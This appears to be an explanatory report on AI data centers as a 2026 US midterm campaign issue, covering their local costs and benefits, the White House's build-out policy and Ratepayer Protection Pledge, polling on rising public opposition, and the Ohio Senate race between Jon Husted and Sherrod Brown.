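# AI and data centers as campaign issues in the 2026 US midterm elections

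## Data centers, the 2026 midterms and the White House's plan to build

AI data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models, became a campaign issue in the United States midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The elections, held halfway through the president's four-year term, covered the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many governorships. President Donald Trump's administration wanted companies to build more data centers quickly. Many towns, including conservative ones, did not want one nearby, and over the summer and autumn some Republican candidates moved away from the White House's position.

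### What a data center is

The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, describes data centers as the physical infrastructure of the internet. They hold servers, the networking equipment that links them, and the machinery that cools, powers and secures it all. Anyone who streams a film or saves photos to the cloud depends on one, as Axios explained in *What even is a data center?* (2026).

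Data centers have existed since the middle of the last century, but the new ones are far larger. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, told the Indiana public-media reporter Rebecca Thiele in *Data centers* that a site using 50 to 175 megawatts or more could count as "hyperscale". According to the World Resources Institute, a current AI data center can draw as much power as 100,000 homes, and many of the larger ones under construction may use up to 20 times that. In Saline Township, Michigan, OpenAI's Stargate venture plans more than 2 million square feet of buildings with a demand of 1.4 gigawatts. Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor and a critic of the industry, equated that demand with that of a million households in the Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?* (2026).

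Counts of US data centers vary depending on what they include. The World Resources Institute counted just over 3,900 sites in January 2026, including planned ones, while the Harvard Gazette reported more than 4,000 in operation and another 3,000 planned or under construction. Virginia has the most, followed by Texas and California.

### What one costs a community, and what it brings

Electricity bills cause the most argument. About three-quarters of Americans buy power from investor-owned monopolies, which spread the cost of plants and wires across all their customers. *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, a paper from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania, describes two ways a data center can raise other people's bills under this system. First, the utility may have to build new lines and plants to serve it, and all customers share the expense. Customers in seven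 states on the PJM grid, which covers much of the Mid-Atlantic and reaches into Ohio, are paying for $4.4 billion of such transmission upgrades. Second, demand can exceed supply in the wholesale power market, which raises the price for every buyer. Thiele reported that the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis found data centers had driven up the price of capacity in PJM, which is what the grid pays power plants to be available. This was expected to add about $16 a month to the average household bill in Ohio.

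It is less clear how much data centers have contributed to the national rise in bills. The World Resources Institute reports that Americans paid almost 10% more for electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and it found evidence that data centers contributed to the increase in at least one region, the Mid-Atlantic. *State utility laws are the primary barrier*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that prices would keep rising even without data centers, since transmission costs have tripled and distribution costs have doubled in two decades. A University of Michigan expert told the public broadcaster WKAR (2025) that the fear of higher bills might be mistaken, citing research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. This is plausible because a very large customer that pays its full share helps cover the grid's fixed costs. Green, by contrast, told the Harvard Gazette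 that bills near data centers often rise "by a factor of two or more", but he gave no source, and the Ohio estimate is far below a doubling.

Cooling can take up to 300,000 gallons of water a day at a mid-sized data center and up to 5 million at a large one, roughly what a small town uses. Two-thirds of the data centers built or begun since 2022 are in places already short of water. Diorio responds that many companies now use closed-loop systems, which recirculate the same water.

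Noise is harder to measure than either. Backup diesel generators can reach 85 to 100 decibels, but they run only some of the time. Neighbors also complain about the cooling equipment, which runs constantly. David Nelson, a noise-control consultant, told Thiele that local limits often overlook low-frequency sound, which gets into houses most easily. Data centers also take up a lot of land, much of it farmland. The average site covered about 224 acres in 2024, well over double the 2022 figure. Michigan Public (2025) reported that some residents do not want a huge industrial building, with its noise and light, to change the character of the place.

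Communities can weigh these drawbacks against the jobs and tax revenue that data centers bring. Construction creates hundreds of well-paid jobs for a year or two. Diorio says the work lasts six to eight years where several data centers are built in one area. Once built, even the largest data centers employ fewer than 150 permanent workers, and some as few as 25, according to a review of more than 1,200 American sites. These jobs can pay well. Google's site in central Ohio offers salaries from about $74,000 for a technician to more than $160,000 for an operations manager.

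The tax case is stronger, though states have given up much of the revenue. One national estimate put government revenue connected with the sector at more than $162 billion in 2023, up from $66 billion in 2017. The head of Indiana's association of counties pointed out to Thiele that a data center adds to a county's tax base without adding children to its schools. But some 35 states offer tax breaks to attract the industry, and Green says that Virginia and Georgia gave up more than a billion dollars that way in a year. Justin Ross, an economist at Indiana University, and his team analyzed the costs and benefits of a new data center in Ohio. They struggled to find a case in which the state as a whole lost, but the gain to the host local government was "pretty small". This helps explain why a governor and a township can disagree about the same project even when both have done the sums correctly.

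### Who approves one

Local governments hold most of the power to approve or stop a data center. In Indiana, which Thiele uses as her example, a company usually talks privately with officials for months before it announces anything. A county or city planning commission then considers whether to rezone the land, often from agricultural to industrial use. Objections may go to a board of zoning appeals. County or city commissioners usually take the final vote, and the public part of the process can be over within a month.

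The secrecy is itself a grievance. Of 31 Virginia municipalities with existing or proposed data centers, 25 had signed non-disclosure agreements with developers. The industry says these agreements protect commercial and security information and let officials learn more than they otherwise would. A local government can impose a moratorium, a temporary halt on approvals, as Jerome Township in Ohio has done. Organized opposition delayed or stopped more than $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, before the administration published its plan to speed up building.

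State legislatures write the tax breaks, and state utility commissions decide what each class of customer pays for electricity. In 2025, for instance, the utility AEP Ohio introduced a rate that makes data centers pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. The federal government oversees wholesale power markets, enforces environmental law and owns a great deal of land, but it does not run zoning boards or set household rates. This limited almost everything the White House tried.

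### The Senate arithmetic

Republicans held both chambers of Congress going into the election. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) called their House majority "razor-thin", and Democrats were favored to win the House.

The Senate was the harder chamber for Democrats to win. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47, according to the Washington Examiner's *The fight for the Senate*. Democrats needed a net gain of four, because Vice President JD Vance could break a 50–50 tie for the Republicans. The president's party had lost Senate seats in 13 of the 20 midterms since the Second World War, by Good Morning America's count, but the 2026 map favored Republicans. They were defending 22 of the 35 seats on the ballot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Hold an Early Edge to Keep Senate Majority in 2026* (2025), but most of those were safe, and PBS reported that the Cook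 Political Report, a forecaster, rated only 11 of the 35 races as even remotely competitive.

Fortune (2026) described the Democrats' original route as holding Michigan, Georgia and New Hampshire and winning Alaska, Maine, North Carolina and Ohio. Those four gains were the minimum they needed. Iowa and Texas became competitive later.

Ohio, one of the four, had been a battleground before moving steadily toward the Republicans, but Democrats had recruited Sherrod Brown, a long-serving senator who lost his seat there in 2024 by roughly four points. His opponent, Jon Husted, had never won a Senate election. According to Fox News' *10 Senate races that could decide control of the chamber*, Ohio's governor had appointed Husted when Vance became vice president, and the 2026 election was for the last two years of Vance's Senate term. Democrats also had to defend an open seat in Michigan, which Trump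 had won in 2024. If they lost it, they would need five gains elsewhere.

Both states had disputes over data centers. In Ohio, landowners withdrew an application to rezone 300 acres of farmland because of strong opposition. In Michigan, a single data-center contract was set to raise the load on the utility DTE Energy by 25%. By April 2026, Green was describing data centers as a hot topic in the state's Senate primaries.

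### The policy, from July 2025 to March 2026

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan treats AI as a contest with China and argues that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and take the economic and military benefits. It says AI needs far more electricity than America has been adding, and that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. It therefore proposes to shorten environmental reviews, open federal land to data centers and keep existing power plants from closing early, under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" In a speech that day, Trump promised that the country would add as much new electricity capacity as China that year, according to E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*.

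Jobs were the other main reason. The plan lists electricians and heating and cooling technicians among the trades the country would need, and proposes apprenticeships to train them. The jobs argument is fair for the construction phase but weaker for the decades that follow, when a data center needs a few dozen staff. The White House emphasizes tax revenue less in its documents than developers do when they make their case to county officials.

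Trump signed an executive order the same day. The order, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power lines, gas turbines, chips and other equipment they depend on. A project can qualify in several ways, for example if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. Trump told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for these projects, possibly including loans, grants and tax incentives. He told agencies to look for "categorical exclusions", which spare whole classes of project a detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act. He also ordered the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to find or offer sites on federal land, including military bases. These instructions apply only to federal agencies, so local governments could still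 refuse to rezone land for data centers.

The White House's next order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), came on 11 December and targeted state AI laws. Trump argued that 50 different sets of AI rules would slow American companies in a race with foreign adversaries. He had the attorney general set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with federal policy, threatened to withhold some of those states' broadband money, and asked two advisers to draft a law that would override such rules nationwide. The draft law was not to override state laws on data-center infrastructure, except through "generally applicable permitting reforms". That exception could be narrow or wide, depending on what Congress calls a permitting reform. The exemption for data-center laws also applies only to the proposed legislation, not to the lawsuits.

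By early 2026 the administration was also talking about electricity bills. In January its National Energy Dominance Council intervened in the PJM power market, saying it aimed to make technology companies pay for the power plants they need. Trump then announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February. Seven companies signed it at the White House on 4 March: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

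The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains five commitments. The companies will "build, bring, or buy" new power supply to meet their new demand and pay its full cost. They will pay for all the power line upgrades their data centers require. They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity. They will hire and train local people. Where possible, they will also lend their backup generators to the grid when power is scarce.

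The companies, utilities and Republicans in Congress praised the signing. According to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), Husted told Trump that the pledge "solves the problem the people were worried about". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made the fullest case for the pledge, arguing that household electricity prices should fall if companies pay for their own power and sell the surplus back to the grid. He contrasted it with Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on new data centers, which he said would halt a construction boom that was raising blue-collar wages.

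Nobody can enforce the pledge as written, because it contains no penalty, no deadline and no body to check compliance. Trump declared the commitments national policy in the proclamation that accompanied the signing, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), but attached no sanction to them. In *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, the law firm Perkins Coie described the approach as industry self-commitment in place of new statutory mandates. Some supporters liked that it was voluntary. An analyst at the Taxpayers Protection Alliance called the approach "sensible" because it leaves companies free to choose how they pay.

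The deeper problem is that states and their utility commissions control what households pay. People in the energy industry raised this doubt within a week, according to RTO Insider's *Questions Raised over Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, concluded that the pledge "does nothing to help consumers". The R Street Institute accepted that the companies were sincere but doubted that bills would fall. In many states the law gives one utility a monopoly, so a data center has little freedom to buy its own supply. The promise to pay for power lines is also hard to carry out, because one line may serve thousands or even millions of customers and no one can say exactly how much of it a data center uses.

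A promise to pay for unused power becomes binding once a state commission writes it into a rate, but Ohio's 85% rule shows that a state could impose such a requirement without the pledge. Later in 2026, the White House also signed up governors, utilities and developers, but Cato Institute energy expert Travis Fisher noted that the pledge was still voluntary.

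## How public opinion turned against data centers

Most Americans had given data centers little thought when the White House published its AI plan in July 2025. A year later, a majority did not want one nearby. Several polling firms asked the same question before and after opinion shifted, so the size of the shift is fairly clear, but its effect on votes is harder to establish.

### An even split in 2025

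In August 2025, Heatmap, an energy and climate news site, asked registered voters whether they would support or oppose a new data center near their home. About 43% supported it and 42% opposed it, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) dates the poll to September and gives 44% support and 42% opposition.

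Support was already falling by then. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) tracks opinion over a longer period, also among registered voters. In March 2025, 51% supported building data centers in their local area and 26% opposed it. By December, support had fallen to 36% and opposition had risen to 52%. Virginia voters had been even more receptive in 2023, when 69% said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, according to *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers* by Halper, Clement and colleagues.

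Few people held these views firmly in 2025. In November the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for Harvard's Salata Institute, which described the public as divided but not overwhelmingly hostile. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, concluded that people judged data centers much like other big industrial projects, as a mix of benefits and burdens. In December, Aton (2025) reported in *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* that most ordinary people were barely paying attention.

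The state elections of November 2025 gave politicians an early warning, though mainly about the cost of living. According to *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026), "affordability" became a buzzword afterwards. Aton wrote that by December electricity costs were becoming a major campaign issue for both parties. Data centers were an obvious thing to blame for high electricity bills, whether or not they had caused them.

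### The shift in 2026

The most useful polls repeated a question, since a quirk in one firm's wording or sample will usually be there both times. Politico's pollster, the London firm Public First, asked 2,093 adults online between 16 and 19 January 2026 about a new data center within three miles of their home. Plautz and Marshall report that 37% supported the idea, 28% opposed it and 36% did neither. When Public First asked again for a poll published on 21 July, 24% supported it and 41% opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026).

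Net support, or support minus opposition, therefore fell 26 points in about six months, from plus 9 to minus 17. The margin of sampling error in January was only 2 points. The share of people who took neither side stayed at roughly 35%, so the change was on balance from support to opposition, not just undecided people turning against data centers. These figures cannot show which individuals changed their views. Seb Wride, Public First's head of polling, said it was rare for political attitudes to change so fast.

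Opposition rose more steeply in Heatmap's later polls. Opposition to a data center nearby went from 42% in August 2025 to 51% in February, about 70% in May and 75% in August 2026, while strong support fell from 13% to 4% over the year. For the August 2026 poll, Embold Research questioned 2,045 registered voters by text message. NationofChange notes that the wording never changed. The largest jump came between February and May, even though technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in that period.

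The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that opposition rose over much the same months. In a survey in February and March, 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area. In a nationally representative survey of 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July, 61% did, and support had fallen from 21% to 14%. The center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) calls this the largest shift on any AI question in its surveys.

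Pew Research Center asked people to judge the effects of data centers instead of a hypothetical project. Its second survey, of 10,548 adults, ran from 20 July to 9 August. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, compares it with January:

| Share calling data centers "mostly bad" for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
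| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | +19 |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | +15 |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | +12 |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | +9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | +9 |

Only 4% thought data centers were mostly good for the environment, energy costs or life nearby. Jobs and tax revenue remained the industry's best arguments, since most people did not think data centers harmed either, but the industry was losing support on those too. In January, around a fifth of Americans or more had been unsure about each of the five effects, so opinion could still shift considerably (Pew Research Center, 2026).

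Support for data centers has fallen in Virginia, a state with long experience of the industry. The Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School interviewed 1,101 registered voters there, most of them by phone, between 26 and 31 March 2026. Only 35% said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, about half the 2023 figure. Support for tax breaks for data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs fell from 61% to 37%.

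Most Virginians (56%) still said data centers were good for job growth. But in Loudoun County, which has cut property taxes by 30% over the past decade with the industry's help, only 25% said data centers had a positive effect on property tax rates. Terry Clower, a public policy professor at the Schar School, told Halper and colleagues that anyone in the county who saw no benefit should look at their tax bill.

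Almost everywhere, opinion turned against data centers most among Democrats. In Virginia, the share comfortable with a new data center fell from 72% to 28% among Democrats and from 67% to 47% among Republicans, according to The American Prospect (2026). In Politico's polls, opposition rose from 33% to 53% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, but only from 26% to 33% among Trump voters.

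Other pollsters found more opposition among Republicans than Politico did. Annenberg put Republican opposition to local data centers at 54%, and Change Research put it at 53–55% in April. About half of Republicans in the April survey supported building data centers nationally, so some may have agreed with the president that the country needed them while opposing one in their own area.

In September, the Associated Press, the research organization NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute published a poll of 3,424 adults, conducted between 7 and 24 July. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports that 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 38% to 60%. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact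 of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) attributes much of the increase to Democrats.

Republicans and Democrats were closer on what to do. Most people in both parties wanted data centers to pay for grid upgrades, as the pledge promised. Majorities of both also wanted to limit the number of new facilities, which conflicted with the White House's other data center policies.

### Why the polls disagree about the level

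Anyone comparing headlines in the summer of 2026 could find opposition at 34% or at 75%. Much of the gap comes from the questions.

Voters are more likely to oppose data centers closer to home. In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, 53% opposed building them across the United States, 65% opposed building them locally, and 73–74% opposed building them on property near their home. A June Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people, reported by EnergyNow (2026), fits this pattern less clearly. In that poll, 64% disagreed that building data centers at a rapid pace was mainly a good thing, while 57% would oppose one in their community. But the first question was about speed, and a person can want data centers built more slowly without opposing one in town.

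Whether a poll offers a neutral answer matters about as much. Gallup surveyed Americans from 2 to 18 March and gave them four choices, from strongly favor to strongly oppose. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% of respondents opposed an AI data center in their area and 27% favored one. Strong opponents made up 48% of all respondents. Annenberg asked about new data centers "in your area" at nearly the same time, but its respondents could say that they neither supported nor opposed them. Opposition was 49%, 22 points below Gallup's figure, while support was only 6 points lower. Many people without a firm view seem to lean against a data center when a pollster makes them choose.

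Three more polls help show the range. The Economist and YouGov asked about a new data center in the respondent's community, and *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) gives the results. Public First put a similar question to 2,007 adults between 8 and 12 August for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors building data centers. ITIF published the results in *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). The consultancy Milltown Partners asked registered voters about a data center near their home, and Axios covered the poll in *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

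| Poll, 2026 | Location in the question | Support | Oppose | Neither, unsure or no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, March | Your area | 27% | 71% | 2% |
| Change Research, April | Your local area | 25–26% | 65% | about 10% |
| Heatmap, May | Near where you live | 21% | 71% | 8% |
| Economist/YouGov, reported in June | Your community | 24% | 60% | 16% |
| Milltown Partners, reported in June | Near your home | 38% | 34% | 28% |
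| Annenberg, June–July | Your area | 14% | 61% | 25% |
| Politico, July | Within three miles of home | 24% | 41% | 35% |
| ITIF, August | Your community | 26% | 46% | 28% |

Opposition is generally lower in polls where more people take neither side, but that does not fully explain the differences between polls. The Annenberg and ITIF polls have similar shares of people in the last column, but their figures for opposition are 15 points apart. Public First ran both the Politico and ITIF polls, so its samples or methods may produce milder results. The Milltown poll is the only one that found more support than opposition, but 49% of its respondents backed a moratorium on new data centers and 16% opposed one.

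Pollsters also got different answers depending on what they told people the data center was for. In the ITIF poll, 42% supported building more data centers in America for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, and 24% opposed it. For data centers that train AI models, support was 31% and opposition 33%. Change Research ran a similar test in April and found almost no effect. It asked half its respondents about facilities that "store information and process data", and national support was only two points higher than when the question mentioned AI. Perhaps by then people assumed a new data center was for AI unless they were told it had another purpose.

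The president's name had a larger effect. In January, half of Politico's respondents supported a plan to build more data centers in the United States. When the question described a push by Trump to build them to develop AI, support fell from 49% to 28% among Harris voters, and from 36% to 15% among people undecided about the midterms. Because the second question introduced both Trump and AI, the drop can't be attributed to either one alone. Barry Rabe, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Plautz and Marshall that both labels had negative associations, but that Trump's seemed especially toxic to those groups.

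People were also more accepting of data centers when poll questions included conditions. Third Way, a center-left think tank, found 43% in favor of data centers in their community if clear rules ensured payment for water and electricity, and 41% against. ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2607091* (2026), a July survey of registered voters, found that only 24% chose to "stop the project from being built", while 73% supported a set of rights for affected communities, including affordable electricity and a say in the process. ARI campaigns for AI regulation, and attractive rights tend to poll well when the question mentions no trade-offs. Still, many opponents seem to have been objecting to the terms on which data centers were being built.

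Many people opposed a nearby data center even on land with no other viable use. In a survey by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), 49% preferred to leave such land empty, while 33% would put a data center there.

Many Americans had no settled view on banning data centers. In March, researchers at the California Institute of Technology surveyed 2,187 people through YouGov. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that 35% supported a national ban, 20% opposed it and 45% were not sure. About 10% supported a ban at some level of government but also supported a data center in their own county. In May, Heatmap asked 4,118 registered voters about a national moratorium. *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* reports that 66% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 55% of Republicans supported one. The two surveys measured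 different opinions, because a temporary halt is easier to support than a ban.

### The reasons people gave

Polls differ on whether electricity bills or the environment mattered more, largely because some pollsters gave people a list to choose from and others let them answer in their own words.

In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centers to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution. About a fifth mentioned traffic, population growth or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI itself. Among the minority who favored data centers, 55% mentioned jobs.

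Concern was much wider when pollsters brought up energy bills. Fortune (2026) reports that 67% of the 6,872 voters in the Milltown poll cited rising energy bills as a reason to oppose construction. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates, according to Brookings. When the Caltech researchers asked people for their biggest environmental concern, more than 45% chose electricity use and 27% chose water.

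Mike Greenfield, who runs Embold Research, told Pluribus News that the growing opposition to data centers was "mostly about energy costs". *The Backlash to the Boom* (Meyer, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who blamed data centers for rising power prices went from 28% in August 2025 to 53% in May 2026. Opposition rose over the same months, which supports Greenfield's explanation.

Gallup's figures fit his account less well. Opposition was 73% among people who worried about the cost and availability of energy and 65% among those who did not, a gap of 8 points. The gap between people who worried about the environment and those who did not was 26 points. The two findings are compatible if worry about bills was so common that it raised opposition in nearly every group. People who disliked data centers for other reasons may also have become more willing to blame the centers for their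 bills.

Support for data centers depended on how they affected energy bills. In January, Plautz and Marshall found that if a local data center added $25 to monthly energy bills, 48% of the people who had been open to one would oppose it. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge therefore addressed a real reason for opposition, but fewer people believed that data centers would not raise their bills.

AI itself may have mattered more than the open answers suggest. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, reports an experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It concludes that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but when they judged a data center they were judging the AI industry. Wride came to a similar view from the ITIF poll.

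Dislike of AI does not easily explain the rise in opposition to data centers, because opinions of AI hardly changed over the same period. In Annenberg's spring survey, 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years. In the summer 39% did, a difference too small to count as a change. Frequent users of AI were more hopeful about it than people who never used it, but they opposed a local data center at nearly the same rate (60%, against 64% of non-users). A stable dislike of AI could still have produced more opposition if people had only recently connected AI with data centers. That would explain why Annenberg's respondents changed their minds about data centers but not about AI, though nobody seems to have tested it directly.

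Axios reports that only 8% of data center opponents in the Milltown poll knew of one near their home. In Politico's January poll, 53% of people living within a mile of a data center would support another, compared with 31% of those at least 20 miles away. Virginians turned against data centers even in regions far from the state's main cluster, although The American Prospect suggested, with Virginia in mind, that living near data centers turns people against them.

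People who live near existing data centers are not typical, though. Ramakrishnan and Sanders note that 87% of existing sites are in urban areas, while most new ones are planned for rural areas. In Heatmap's August poll, opposition among rural voters exceeded support by 63 points.

### How much it mattered to voters

A person can dislike data centers but vote based on other issues. Pollsters measured opposition to data centers far more often than salience, the weight an issue carries in someone's vote.

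In January, nearly half of Politico's poll respondents expected data centers to become a campaign issue in their area within five years. But data centers ranked low when people chose the country's top issues, and the cost of living came first, at 50%. In Emerson College's July survey of 1,100 likely voters, *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), 27% named the economy as their top issue, 16% immigration and 13% healthcare.

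These lists may understate the issue a little. Someone angry about an electricity bill will probably choose "the economy" or "the cost of living", even if they blame a data center. Brookings observed that candidates were combining affordability, electricity rates and data centers into a single story for this reason. It also called data centers a top issue of the midterms, but based this on candidates' behavior and the shift in opinion rather than on how voters ranked the issue.

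In Pennsylvania, a Quinnipiac University poll found in July that 56% of voters approved of Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat running for re-election, but only 24% approved of how he was handling data centers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Many voters evidently liked him despite disliking his record on the issue. Shapiro still treated it as a political risk. In August he announced what he called the nation's strictest guardrails for data centers, and he and his Republican opponent attacked each other for having supported data centers in the past.

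Local politicians could lose their seats over a particular project. The city council of Independence, Missouri, voted five to four to approve a data center with generous tax rebates. Two of the five supporters were up for re-election in 2026, and both lost their primaries. On 1 September voters recalled a third, with 68% voting to remove him, according to Electoral-vote.com's *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026). Voters in a council election can judge the people who approved a specific data center, while a Senate election covers many more subjects.

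The Associated Press and NORC released another national poll on 8 October, about two weeks before ABC News published *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China, the White House's main reason for building quickly.

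Trump's handling of AI drew 67% disapproval. But few Americans thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so Democrats could not assume that his unpopularity on AI would win them votes.

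## The Ohio Senate race between Jon Husted and Sherrod Brown

Neither party had a clear national advantage on AI, but in Ohio the Democrats were running against a Republican who had helped bring data centers to the state. Jon Husted was Ohio's lieutenant governor from 2019 until January 2025, when the governor appointed him to the Senate. His Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, began attacking Husted's record on data centers on television in July 2026. About six weeks later, Republicans warned AI companies that they could lose the seat over data centers. *'Pitchfork Populism' Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio's U.S. Senate Race* (Gearino, 2026) reports that the issue had barely registered with the candidates a year earlier.

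### Husted's record and the sales-tax exemption

In early 2019, a month after Husted took office, Google said it would spend $600 million on its first big data center in Ohio, in New Albany, near Columbus. Husted said the state was becoming "the tech capital of the Midwest". According to Sivaraman's *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers*, Husted publicized a $7.8 billion investment by Amazon in June 2023, this time mentioning AI. A year later he praised Google for investing another $2.3 billion in central Ohio. As late as 2025, he told Signal Ohio, a nonprofit news organization, that a leading technology state needed investments like these.

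Ohio also exempts large data centers from sales tax on new equipment. The legislature created the exemption in 2011, eight years before Husted became lieutenant governor, and it drew little attention. Its cost depends on how much equipment companies buy, so it stayed modest while the industry was small. Google's New Albany deal, for example, came with a reported tax break of $43.5 million over 15 years. The cost rose when companies began building for AI. Signal Ohio reported that the exemption cost the state $1.6 billion in 2025, not counting local sales tax, compared with an official estimate of $135 million.

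The tax exemption cost nearly 12 times its estimate, which made it easy to attack. The Data Center Coalition responds that the industry paid more than $1.1 billion in state and local taxes in Ohio in 2024, and that all the neighboring states also have policies to attract data centers. Nobody can say exactly what Ohio would have collected without the exemption, since some companies would have built elsewhere.

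The Republican majority in the legislature had already voted in the summer of 2025 to end the tax exemption for data centers, but Governor Mike DeWine, with whom Husted had served, vetoed the measure. DeWine paused new exemptions in May 2026. In June, Republican legislators discussed shrinking the tax break instead, but they couldn't agree on how and left for the summer.

Ohio has more than 200 data centers, the fifth most of any state, according to figures from the state's consumer advocate cited in ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026). *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio's Elections?* (Downs, 2026) reports that another 80 could open by 2030.

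The largest project is on federal land in Pike County, in southern Ohio, where the developer SB Energy plans to build a data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The Times Leader's *Data centers front and center in Ohio Senate race* (2026) puts its power demand at 8 gigawatts, while Sivaraman gives 10. Even the lower figure is more than five times the demand of the Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan. The project could bring 35,000 jobs through 2032. OpenAI confirmed its part in mid-August, while Brown's ads were on the air.

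### Brown's advertisements

Brown's position was fairly mild at the start of the summer. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said that investors should pay for data centers' electricity, "not the people who live in Zanesville", and that he hadn't heard of the campaign to put a ban on the Ohio ballot. Later in June, he told Spectrum News that Ohio should end the tax break.

Brown's first television ad about data centers began running in the week before 14 July, according to *Data centers heat up Ohio Senate race* (Cama, 2026). The narrator called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", a label from a March Cleveland.com article, and said he had cut "sweetheart tax deals" while residents "watched their electricity bills explode". Signal Ohio pointed out that Brown did not say in the ad what he would do differently.

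He had released two more ads by 20 July, according to *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters* (Parks, 2026). In one of his July ads, he promised that data centers would pay the full cost of their electricity.

Several news organizations reported that Brown had spent "millions" on these ads. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) cites an NPR analysis of figures from the tracking firm AdImpact, which found that spending on ads mentioning data centers in all Senate races came to roughly $5.3 million from January to August. Brown's side therefore can't have spent more than roughly that amount by the end of the summer. This was a lot for a Senate race, but candidates and groups in the Georgia governor's race had spent $12.8 million. Husted aired no ads on the topic.

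Brown's claim that Husted recruited data centers to Ohio was well supported. In an ad that PBS broadcast, the narrator says Husted spent years "aggressively recruiting data centers to the state", and Husted's own press releases support this. WCPO's *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried* (2026) also judges it accurate that he helped bring many of them to Ohio.

In interviews, Brown overstated Husted's role by calling him the "point man" for "230 or 240 new data centers", roughly every data center in Ohio. Companies had committed to some of those before Husted became lieutenant governor, including Meta's first in New Albany, which dates from 2017.

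He also accused Husted of giving corporations more than $2.5 billion in tax breaks. The amount is plausible, since the exemption cost $1.6 billion in 2025 alone, but Husted was only one of the people responsible. He backed the tax breaks as lieutenant governor and, as Brookings notes, called data centers a tremendous economic opportunity for Ohioans. But the legislature had created the exemption, and DeWine preserved it with a veto after Husted had left for Washington.

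The weakest claim was about electricity bills. Ads from Brown's supporters said Husted had caused them "to spike by thousands of dollars". The average Ohio bill did rise by more than 53% between June 2021 and June 2026, far more than it did nationally, but data centers were only one cause. At the estimated $16 a month that data centers would add to the average Ohio household's bill, it would take more than ten years to pay an extra $2,000.

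*Data Centers, Ohio's Electric Grid, and Your Power Bill* (Goodnight, 2026), from the advocacy group Innovation Ohio, gives a much higher estimate. It forecasts a cost of $70 a month for the average family in 2028, which would add up to $2,000 in about two and a half years. Neither estimate supports the claim that data centers had already cost the typical household thousands of dollars by the summer of 2026, let alone that Husted had.

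### Brown's own record and Husted's retreat

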